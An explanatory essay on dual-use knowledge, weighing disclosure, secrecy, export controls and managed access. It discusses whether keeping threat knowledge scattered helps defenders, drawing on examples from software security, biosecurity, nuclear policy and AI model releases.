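# Does controlling the spread of dual-use knowledge keep defence ahead of threats?

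## Dual-use knowledge and the ways its spread is controlled

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial or protective ones. For example, a security researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program has to decide whom to tell. If she tells only the company that makes the program, the company can fix the flaw, but it may also delay acting on her report while a criminal finds the same flaw. If she publishes at once, every user can learn of the danger, but so can every attacker, before a fix exists. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a long dispute over this choice. Practitioners argued for full disclosure, which forces defenders to act. Software vendors and computer emergency response teams preferred coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then telling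 the public after a set period or once a fix exists.

The problem of dual-use knowledge is older than computing. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Benefits and Risks of Nuclear, Biological, and Information Technologies* (2016), the astrophysicist Robert Rosner recalled that the chemistry behind fireworks in Imperial China was used in fire arrows in the tenth century. The problem also arises outside weapons research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy.

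The researcher's report contains threat knowledge, the part of dual-use knowledge that concerns what attack is possible or how it works. Defenders need this part too, since a programmer can hardly repair a security hole without knowing where it is. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge to more people over time. It can happen without publication, through gossip and theft, and even a paper in an open archive can go unread for years by anyone who would misuse it.

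The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending against attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a shift towards defenders as one that makes attacks costlier or less consequential. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply the idea to individual pieces of knowledge, asking how much each helps attackers relative to defenders. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a state towards a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A report of a software flaw is more useful to defenders, because it leads fairly directly to a repair.

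One argument for controlling the spread of threat knowledge is that defence improves faster than attack only while that knowledge stays scattered across many sources that nobody has combined. The opposing view is that openness helps defenders more. The answer depends in large part on which form of knowledge would be controlled and how.

### The forms knowledge takes

Knowledge of the flaw the researcher found can spread in several forms. The simplest is the idea that someone can break into the program. Data adds details, such as which versions have the flaw. A written method explains the attack, and a working tool carries it out for whoever runs it. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not convey, such as an experienced tester's sense of why something that should work keeps failing.

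Guarding documents does not stop others from learning that a technology works, and that knowledge alone can be useful. In 2009 General Electric Hitachi applied for an American licence to build a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist who spoke at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences meeting, warned of a demonstration effect, where other countries may try to recreate the technology once one has commercialised it, even if no proprietary details leak. He presented this only as a risk, and he expected that the company would almost certainly never build the plant, for commercial reasons.

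Different forms of published knowledge help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe write that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A strong scientific insight helps skilled groups that were close to reaching it themselves. Computer code matters more to less skilled people, because skilled readers can rebuild it from the paper. The trained weights of an AI model, which are the numbers a training run produces, help people who could not have paid for that run. So a laboratory that publishes its paper but withholds the code mainly shuts out less skilled attackers and defenders.

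Withholding one form of dual-use knowledge has not necessarily shut people out for long, because they can often work it out from another form. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the larger trained versions, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that partial publication was futile. Their success is decent evidence that withholding a tool achieves little once the method is public and people have the means to apply it. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that one should consider all wrongdoers, not only the most capable, and many fraudsters could not have done what those students did.

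Software companies have a similar difficulty with source code, the readable text from which they build a program. Many sell the program but keep the source private. Happe and colleagues note that language models can convert finished programs back into source code, so withholding the source protects it less than it did. Tacit knowledge has traditionally been the hardest kind to spread, since people usually acquire it through hands-on practice in the laboratory. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose AI systems can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, including tailored help with troubleshooting laboratory work.

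### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for these dangers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition deliberately excludes false information, such as a report that a dangerous drug is safe, even though it can also hurt people.

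Bostrom classifies the hazards partly by what is passed on, and three of his types bear on control. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the time a family will return home, which a burglar could use. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, a child who learns that the birthday presents are already in the house can start searching without knowing which cupboard they are in. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already "known". Censorship can do this, and Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that he calls "rather dull", which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

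Discussing dangerous information can create an attention hazard even if every fact is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and faces a vast search for the effective ones, so a discussion that singles out the most potent shortens the search. This is his answer to people who want to publish, who often say that the material is public anyway. Clumsy attempts at suppression can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

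None of this settles how much to control. Bostrom catalogued the hazards but did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Sometimes the harm from partial information can be remedied by providing more information. Better estimates are hard to get in the most serious fields, partly because the estimates can themselves be hazardous. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers who study whether AI helps people develop weapons risk breaking national security law or treaties, so they often test harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Relevant government data is also often classified, so secrecy reduces the evidence available for judging the case for secrecy.

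### The instruments of control

Governments, journals, companies and individual researchers can slow the spread of dual-use knowledge in several ways. The table lists these roughly from strictest to loosest. The order is only approximate because, for example, a redaction with no end date can be more restrictive than an export licence that officials routinely grant.

| Instrument | Who decides | What they withhold | From whom | For how long |
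|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy by law | A government | Whatever it classifies | Everyone without clearance | Until the government declassifies it |
| Export control | Governments, often working from a common list | Listed goods, software and technical information | Foreign recipients without a licence | As long as the item stays on the list |
| Conditions on research funding | The funding agency, or the government behind it | Money, and so the findings it would have paid for | Researchers who depend on that money | Until the policy changes |
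| Redaction of papers | Authors and editors, sometimes on official advice | Selected details, usually of method | Ordinary readers | Often with no set end |
| Delay | The finder or developer, often by agreement with whoever can repair the problem | The whole finding, or its most usable part | The public | Usually weeks or months |
| Managed access | Whoever holds the data or tool, or a regulator | Sensitive data, findings or tools | Anyone who has not passed vetting | As long as the holder keeps the conditions in place |
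| Voluntary restraint | The researcher or laboratory | Whatever they choose not to pursue or publish | Everyone else | Until they change their minds or somebody else publishes |

The law can keep a technology secret without anyone having decided whether it should exist. In the laser enrichment case, Acton said, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested only whether the company could handle classified information properly. Congress and the executive branch left everything to the commission, which granted the licence, and no part of the government weighed the danger that the technology would spread. Secrecy may also serve insiders' own interests. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz's essay "The Weapon of Openness", which argues that access to classified information is the chief source of power for many insiders. That is a reason to be somewhat sceptical when they say that publication would be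 dangerous, but not to assume they are always wrong.

Export controls have a record of restricting more than their drafters intended. A 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, added controls on software for breaking into computers. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 also covers such software. Critics said that these rules hinder routine defensive work, including sharing information about flaws across borders and running international bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Happe and colleagues recount that after a backlash from researchers and major vendors between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to implement the amendment as originally written, and the amendment's scope was later narrowed to allow benign work.

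Conditions on research funding apply earlier than the other instruments, before there is anything to publish. The current American rules date from July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice from ASPR, the US government's office for health preparedness, says they bar federal money for two categories of work. One is dangerous gain-of-function research, which means enhancing a biological agent's properties in ways that make it more dangerous, according to the definition reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*. The other is research in foreign countries of concern or by foreign entities of concern. Everyone involved in a project must attest that it falls outside these categories before funding or work may proceed, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous research. According to ASPR, the policy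 is not meant to impede researchers' ability to publish. It replaced a policy that was only two years old.

Funding conditions bind only people who want the money. At the American Academy of Arts and Sciences meeting, biosecurity scholar Elisa Harris complained that a 2012 American policy left out private work altogether and covered only research on fifteen listed agents. The 2026 rules have a gap for knowledge produced with AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the guidance sets up a group to monitor advances where biology meets AI, including life sciences research done wholly on computers, but does not outright call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. The ban on funding an experiment is less useful if a model can work out what the experiment would have found.

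Redaction, used mainly by biology journals, lets a paper appear with some details missing. Delay eventually releases everything, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students, objected that OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back for several months when software researchers often wait only about one. A month can be enough for software because a vendor can often write a fix in that time, but nobody can issue a fix for readers who believe plausible text.

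Managed access means giving sensitive data, findings or tools only to vetted users, in tiers. The process can be very informal. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that others could study how to detect it, and for a time researchers could get the larger versions by emailing the team. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system, with five tiers of data about pathogens. The lowest tier holds the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved users would run their programs in a secure computing environment, and only outputs that had passed a check could leave. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

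Nothing enforces voluntary restraint, and it works only while everyone who holds the knowledge shares the custom. In 2003 a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze, published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing a flaw was normal in his own field, where a vendor can fix software over the internet. But Blaze himself wrote that for these locks there was no simple or completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe use the dispute to warn against applying one field's disclosure habits to another. On a scale from secrecy to openness, they place the Manhattan Project at one end, people who find software flaws at the other, and locksmiths and influenza researchers in between.

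### Controlling materials and equipment

An attacker who knows how to do something may still lack the means. Governments can therefore control materials and equipment instead of knowledge, though export controls often cover both. Acton thought nuclear technology suited this approach unusually well. The main concern is a few materials, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and their quantity mostly stays constant, which makes oversight relatively easy. Governments also remain central to the industry. Pathogens are harder to keep track of because they reproduce. American law still requires people and facilities that work with certain listed pathogens to register and undergo background checks. Bengio and colleagues also describe screening of synthetic DNA orders, which is meant to stop malicious buyers from getting material they could not easily obtain otherwise.

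Such controls have one large advantage over secrecy, which is that they can still stop a person who already has the knowledge. But they depend on someone, such as a supplier, who can withhold the means to use it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* identifies this as the point where automated research is distinctively dangerous, because systems may combine technical knowledge with planning, purchasing and physical execution. It recommends restricting what such systems can buy or synthesise on their own.

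Software attacks involve few physical goods that can be controlled. Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a biological laboratory, which limits abuse, with the minimal cost of using an off-the-shelf language model to attack computers. An attacker with a working tool and a network connection needs no rare material or supplier's consent, so the defender has to fix the flaw or keep the attacker from getting the knowledge and the tool.

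## The argument that scattered threat knowledge keeps defence ahead

To keep threat knowledge scattered is to prevent it from becoming concentrated, but knowledge can be concentrated in three different senses.

### Three meanings of "concentrated"

Knowledge can be called concentrated when it is widely spread, as when a town has a high concentration of people who know a secret. It can also be called concentrated when it is assembled, meaning that one source holds so much of it that a user needs little else, or when it is exclusive, meaning that only a few parties hold it. Assembled knowledge may be exclusive or widely spread, since a complete method could sit in one government safe or on a public website. Exclusive knowledge may be a fragment, such as a software flaw known only to the agency that found it.

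A control can lower one of these and raise another. For example, companies that screen DNA orders check them against a list of dangerous sequences. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) proposes that a scientist who discovers a new threat should report it privately to the curators of such a list instead of publicly. The curators would add it among plausible decoys, so the system could block orders without revealing which entries were real. Far fewer people would learn of the threat, so its spread would fall. But a few curators would know about many threats, which would make the knowledge more exclusive. It would also be closer to assembled, because a thief who could tell the real entries from the decoys would have the whole collection. Esvelt writes that "even highly classified information can seldom be protected forever".

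The argument about defence is mainly about whether someone can put the scattered pieces of threat knowledge together. It is compatible with a good deal of ordinary publishing, as long as nobody publishes the last missing piece. It gives no reason to want exclusive knowledge for its own sake, though controls often make knowledge exclusive.

### Where the argument comes from

No author seems to have stated the claim about concentration outright. The version here is reconstructed from work on related ideas, and Esvelt's paper comes closest to stating it.

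The most extreme case of assembled knowledge is a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Nuclear bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with common objects. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, physicists would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would find the method independently, and people would eventually, probably soon, start destroying cities.

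Bostrom uses these "easy nukes" to illustrate the hypothesis that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crime and at cooperating with one another. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The danger in the nuclear example comes from what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. His argument is rather poor support for controlling knowledge, because he calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" and the general remedies he considers are intensive surveillance and strong global governance.

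His more modest principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or at least soon afterwards. The order can matter even if people eventually invent everything. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. People could perhaps have invented them before long sea voyages began and so prevented massive epidemics in the New World. He suggests that the first to try something similar may have been the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who developed and taught defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. The argument about scattered knowledge applies this principle to what people know.

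Esvelt applies this argument to viruses. In 2022 he argued that there was no credible public example of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, although thousands of trained people could already make viruses from published instructions. Anyone who publicly identified such a virus would tell all of them which one to make. He wants that knowledge withheld, by treaty if possible, while governments build ways to detect outbreaks and prevent infection. He worries most about people he calls zealots, who want mass death and are not deterred by threats of punishment. Most of them could not do original research, but a few might be able to follow instructions.

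Esvelt has followed a rule like this himself. In 2013 he thought of the CRISPR-based gene drive, a way to spread an engineered gene through an entire wild species, and told nobody until he was confident that it favoured defence. A gene drive takes many generations to spread, sequencing can detect it, and a second gene drive can overwrite it. If a threat has no countermeasure yet but could have one, he thinks the discoverer should keep quiet while developing the countermeasure. If no countermeasure is feasible, he thinks the discoverer should never disclose the threat.

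### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. An attacker needs a complete method in one pair of hands.
2. Many defences are general, and they improve without exact knowledge of each threat.
3. Defence takes time to build and deploy.
4. Assembled knowledge removes the attacker's main obstacle at once.
5. Controls can delay assembly at a cost defenders can bear.

An attacker who works alone needs the whole method, but a state can employ specialists who each know a part. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the Second World War. Spies helped, but Bostrom writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Small groups can recruit specialists too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, who started its biological weapons programme in 1990. A supporter of the argument can reply that every recruit is another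 person who might go to the police, and that powerful states have little use for a pandemic they cannot confine to their enemies.

A harder problem is that some attackers may need only a hint. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) suggests that for some dangerous technologies, knowing they are possible may be almost enough to bring them about. Nielsen thinks this happened with AI, where early warnings of danger seem to have inspired several people to start what became the leading companies. So the first premise is most plausible for individuals and small groups who could follow a method but not work one out.

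General defences are easiest to find in biology. Esvelt wants to sequence the genetic material in airport wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially, which does not require knowing the threat in advance. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) proposes better protective equipment for essential workers, along with ventilation and germicidal lights in buildings. But a vaccine is specific to a threat, and Esvelt accepts that tests for a known sequence are considerably more sensitive than a general search.

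He answers that there are too many candidate viruses for knowledge of any one to help much. He uses an estimate that viruses capable of causing a pandemic outnumber the severe natural pandemics in a typical century by more than a hundred to one. Any virus that researchers identified would therefore probably never have caused such a pandemic. This answer does not carry over to software, where general defences, such as confining a program to limit the damage from a flaw, leave the flaw itself in place.

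The least controversial premise is that defence takes time. According to Gopal and colleagues, it took 586 days to develop covid-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. In a future pandemic, the American government aims to make vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing the virus. But the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing.

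*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or decades, because operators cannot interrupt it or its developer has gone out of business. Frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are patched much sooner. A mathematical model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) suggests why speed matters. In the model, the chance of at least one breach is sensitive to how fast defenders detect an attack compared with how fast the attacker overcomes each defence, especially when there are few defences. To make up for a loss of relative speed, defenders have to increase the number of defences linearly.

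People disagree more about whether defenders will use extra time. Nielsen notes that much of safety is a public good, which markets undersupply. A threat might frighten governments into paying for defences, but only if it is published. However, covid-19 had killed perhaps 20 million people by the end of 2022, and Gopal and colleagues still found few large government investments in stopping transmission. If a real pandemic didn't prompt that investment, publishing details of a hypothetical one might not either. The lack of investment is also a problem for advocates of delay, because extra time only helps if defenders use it to build defences.

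Esvelt offers a rough calculation to support the premise that assembled knowledge removes the main obstacle at once. He assumes a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody deliberately releases a given virus once researchers have publicly identified it as capable of causing a pandemic. Over a century, that comes to about one expected release. He uses an estimate that the same virus would have had less than a one in a hundred chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. So identifying it would kill about a hundred people for every person it might save, even if the knowledge allowed health agencies to prevent the natural outbreak perfectly. The result depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, which he judged from a few historical cases such as Endo's. If the risk were 0.01 per cent a year, the expected harm and benefit would be about equal.

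One objection is that attackers may lack skill or materials rather than knowledge. Esvelt thinks that detailed published instructions have greatly reduced the need for tacit knowledge, and he estimates that a typical advance takes about five years to spread from a leading laboratory to undergraduates. Yet he also expects that screening all DNA orders could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, which implies that attackers need materials as well as knowledge.

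The evidence is mixed for the last premise, that controls can delay assembly without doing too much harm. Sandberg reviews many attempts to restrict technology and finds that none of the bans worked completely. The American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but code was too easy to copy and carry abroad. Secrecy orders on patents seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and they reduced follow-on work even after officials lifted them. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it or when one body makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

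Facts about a virus or a software flaw seem hard to ban. But Sandberg also finds that research is easier to restrain than technology, because most researchers work openly in organisations that try to obey the law. Esvelt relies on this when he argues that his treaty would only need to stop reputable scientists who had not thought about security, since nobody would believe unverified results from a rogue group. He adds that little would be lost, because the experiments he wants to stop do not help develop vaccines or antiviral drugs.

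One person can still undo everybody else's restraint. Bostrom calls a version of this the unilateralist's curse. If many people each decide independently whether to publish, even a very unwise publication becomes likely. But he thinks a month's delay could be important if a technology poses a significant risk every month until defences are ready.

### The case for openness

The main argument for openness is that more people looking at a problem will find and fix more of it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that public software code helps defenders more than hackers because flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to improve the code. He contrasts this with armies, which do not publish the locations of their land mines because outsiders have little to teach them. Attackers in computing do have reasons for secrecy. *The Impact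 of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that revealing too much about a cyber threat lets defenders make it ineffective, whereas threatening to use a nuclear missile may achieve more than using it.

Openness may matter in biology because defenders have few other advantages. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a 2025 RAND Corporation report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, lists five differences between attack and defence. Four favour attackers: pathogens spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines, attacks cost less than defences, defenders must prepare for a huge number of possible threats, and attackers can fail repeatedly and try again. The only difference that favours defenders is their better access to tools and knowledge, including open science. A clumsy control could take away part of that advantage. But according to the summary, the advantage may also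 shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use, which is a reason to try to slow attackers down.

Secrecy can leave defenders ignorant, and Esvelt accepts a surprising amount of that ignorance. He argues that training biologists to recognise dual-use research will do more harm than good as long as they feel they should publish every danger they find. Yet he also complains that one agency worked for over a dozen years towards a public, ranked list of threatening viruses, apparently without its scientists or even national security experts noticing the danger. People are unlikely to notice a hazard they have never learned to recognise. He wants outside security experts to review research proposals. This might help, but most biologists would then depend on a small group to spot dangers for them.

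Exclusive knowledge also gives power to whoever holds it. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish an article containing secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Bostrom quotes its author, Howard Morland, who thought that letting a few designated experts declare topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns about relying too much on governance.

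Centralised defensive tools can protect people better than tools they could build themselves. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of Google's spam filter, which works better because it learns from so many users. But the damage is greater if somebody compromises a central system. *The dual use gap* also warns that frontier AI companies and large enterprises might get the best defensive AI while schools, hospitals and the maintainers of open-source software face faster attacks without it.

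Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build technologies that help defence more than attack, without handing more power to central authorities. He set out the idea in "My techno-optimism", an essay covered by Fortune (2023), and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), whose name is short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin agrees that a world that favours attackers is dangerous, partly because someone may pose as a protector and then stay in charge permanently. But he thinks that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples include governments funding research that may have caused the covid-19 pandemic, and the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second example is better evidence, because the origin of the pandemic is disputed.

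The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that if superintelligent AI may be only a few years away, speeding up good technologies isn't enough and someone must also slow down the bad ones. He responded by proposing to make people legally liable if they use, supply or build AI that causes harm. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He regards both measures as stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. But unlike secrecy, they would give defenders more time without withholding knowledge from them.

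### Whether defence can get ahead at all

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance rarely moves far, although both sides tend to assume that it can. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed defenders. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable change in biological attacks. Deaths in war as a share of population vary greatly from year to year, but show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are usually defenders too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that makes attack easier may not change the balance of power much.

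This evidence relies on the amount of damage, which is a poor measure of how easy it is to attack. People put valuable things online only if they can mostly protect them, so a large shift towards defence might lead to a bigger internet instead of fewer thefts. Encryption seems to have made such a shift. Experts could once break many of the codes that people relied on, but now anyone can download free software whose encryption even governments struggle to break. Long-run averages are also little help in judging the risk of a single enormous disaster, especially since only a civilisation that has survived can calculate them. Tabarrok gives a good reason to doubt predictions that the next technology will transform the balance between attack and defence, but much less reassurance about a weapon that could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone used it.

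Others doubt that inventing defences is enough to make defence win. An essay from The Course Correct criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration" and argues that there is no single balance between attack and defence to shift. It defines a balance as the cost of an attack compared with the cost of defending against it, for a particular attacker, defender and aim. Suppose country A would have to spend three times as much to attack its rival, country B, as B would spend on defence, a ratio of 3:1. Suppose B could attack A for a sixth of what A would spend on defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the ratios gives 1:2, which is less than one, so both countries have a reason to prefer attack.

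The first country could build walls that raise the 1:6 ratio to 1:1. The product would then be 3:1, and both countries would have reason to prefer defence. But in the essay's example, a third country has secret biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls would remove that fear, so a defence against one enemy would make an attack by another more likely.

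This is less of a problem with lone terrorists, because it is clear who is attacking and who is defending, but defences might fail against them for other reasons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive acceleration because it would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. In such a field, a temporary control would only postpone the harm. Research on defence may also help attackers, and Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether defensive AI will bring a net security benefit.

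### Five conditions to test

A control on threat knowledge is likely to keep defence ahead to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Attackers would not get the knowledge soon anyway. Theft or rediscovery can end the delay, and if attackers already have the knowledge, a control keeps it only from defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a finding by Shapiro and Siegel that the effect of publishing information useful to terrorists depends partly on how likely they are to hold it already.
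2. The knowledge is what attackers lack. One missing fact can be decisive if they have everything else, but withholding it adds little if they also lack skill or materials that they cannot easily get.
3. Defenders can use the delay. Somebody has to be working on a repair or a more general protection, and be able to deploy it before attackers catch up.
4. The control holds. It is weaker when many people could each publish the knowledge on their own, or when it creates a collection worth stealing.
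5. The control does not blind the defenders. Those who have to build and use the protection, including people outside governments and large companies, need to know enough about the threat to do so.

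## When delay favours defenders: the deciding factors and a model

The five conditions are matters of degree, and some can favour delay while others favour immediate publication. Attackers might be close to finding a software flaw, for example, while the vendor is even closer to fixing it. Deciding whether to delay publication therefore means comparing the speeds and abilities of the two sides. Several researchers have tried to do this, some with lists of factors and others with mathematical models.

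### Who gains from publication

The first factor Shevlane and Dafoe list is whether attackers would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers also often say that a rival group will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this as a reason to publish, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That rule is sensible if the field can coordinate, but otherwise it doesn't predict what rivals will do. If a rival will publish next month, holding back delays publication by a month at most.

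Attackers also have to absorb the knowledge and apply it. They may never read the paper, or they may lack the skills and equipment it requires. Knowledge meant for defence can help them too. Researchers used the detector for Grover, a fake news generator, to discard the articles it recognised, and the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same, which is a reason not to make it freely available.

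These two factors set the limits of the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes even very capable attackers. A ready-made program that exploits a software flaw extends the zone down to people with hardly any skill.

Defenders have a similar zone. A large technology company can often work out for itself what a paper would have told it. For others, publication may suggest a solution or simply raise the alarm. An alarm is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology. After that, much depends on how many extra people will work on a solution, whether one exists and how costly it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast four kinds of knowledge on these last two points:

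| Knowledge | Is there a fix? | How hard is it to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, often within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely | Easy, since many programs update themselves over the internet |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes, but some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against | Impossible if there is no treatment or vaccine to spread |
| How to derive a master key | Only giving up master keys, which are useful | Very hard, since somebody has to change the locks in each building |
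| How to make a nuclear weapon | No adequate one | The minor protections that exist do not require knowledge of the design |

Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly any better at protecting their own, except that nuclear weapons can deter an attacker who fears retaliation.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI research resembles the locks more than the software. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People rely on recognising voices, and they can't change that habit in a few weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. But they were writing in 2020, mainly about AI that imitates people. AI that finds software flaws produces knowledge that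 defenders can act on much more easily.

Whether attackers would learn a secret anyway also depends on how often they can try. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from two slogans that seem to conflict. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says loose lips sink ships. Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure would help each side. The computer experts are right if it would mainly help defenders, and the military is right if it would mainly help attackers. If disclosure would help both a great deal, deciding how to share the information is hard. If it would help neither, the information may as well be public.

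Swire explains the difference by arguing that a hidden defence works best against a first attack. Soldiers may get only one chance to storm a base, but hackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program again and again, learning from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights his variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire thinks secrecy is much more useful in surveillance, presumably because people learn little about a hidden microphone by talking near it.

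Whether defenders can share a secret among themselves also matters. An army knows who its members are and can order them to repair a weakness. The maker of a popular program may be unable to reach its users without also reaching attackers, and it can't order anyone to install a fix. Swire therefore expects disclosure to help defenders more when they are numerous, hard to identify and under nobody's command.

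### When both sides are searching

A government that withholds information from terrorists may also be withholding it from people who would have found a weakness first. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, model a race in which the government searches for weaknesses to protect, terrorists search for weaknesses to attack, and publishing general information speeds up both searches. The government fixes more weaknesses the longer terrorists look for a better target, so when it searches much faster than they do, terrorists do best to attack early and settle for a poor target. Publishing anything is a mistake if the terrorists search much faster than the government.

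Shapiro and Siegel think terrorists are very unlikely to be much faster than a government that publishes, because such a government can draw on the whole of society. In one of their examples, two researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to study the system that checked visitors entering the United States. They found that known terrorists could exploit the system, and that a change in procedure would improve it even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The programme's managers had never considered the weakness, so they had not consulted anyone with the right expertise. This is a problem for managed access, which relies on someone knowing in advance who needs the data. Shapiro and Siegel's argument is weaker against a hostile state, which may have plenty of analysts of its own.

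Once the government has found a weakness, publishing it makes terrorists more likely to know about it but may make an attack less likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that terrorists already know about a weakness, and that they will attack if they do. Publication would make it certain that they know, but would prompt repairs that cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent. The overall chance of a successful attack would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. If there were only a 20 per cent chance that they already knew, publication would raise the overall chance of a successful attack from 10 to 30 per cent.

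The government could instead tell only the target's owner, but the owner may not act. American power companies began seriously stockpiling spare components only after many articles had described how vulnerable the grid was. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threats that nuclear plants must prepare for, it left out certain weapons because the industry thought defending against them would be too expensive. Shapiro and Siegel argue that publicity can create pressure to spend more in such cases. They also warn that protecting one site can shift an attack to another, so a government might do better to keep a weakness secret if the likely alternative target is more valuable.

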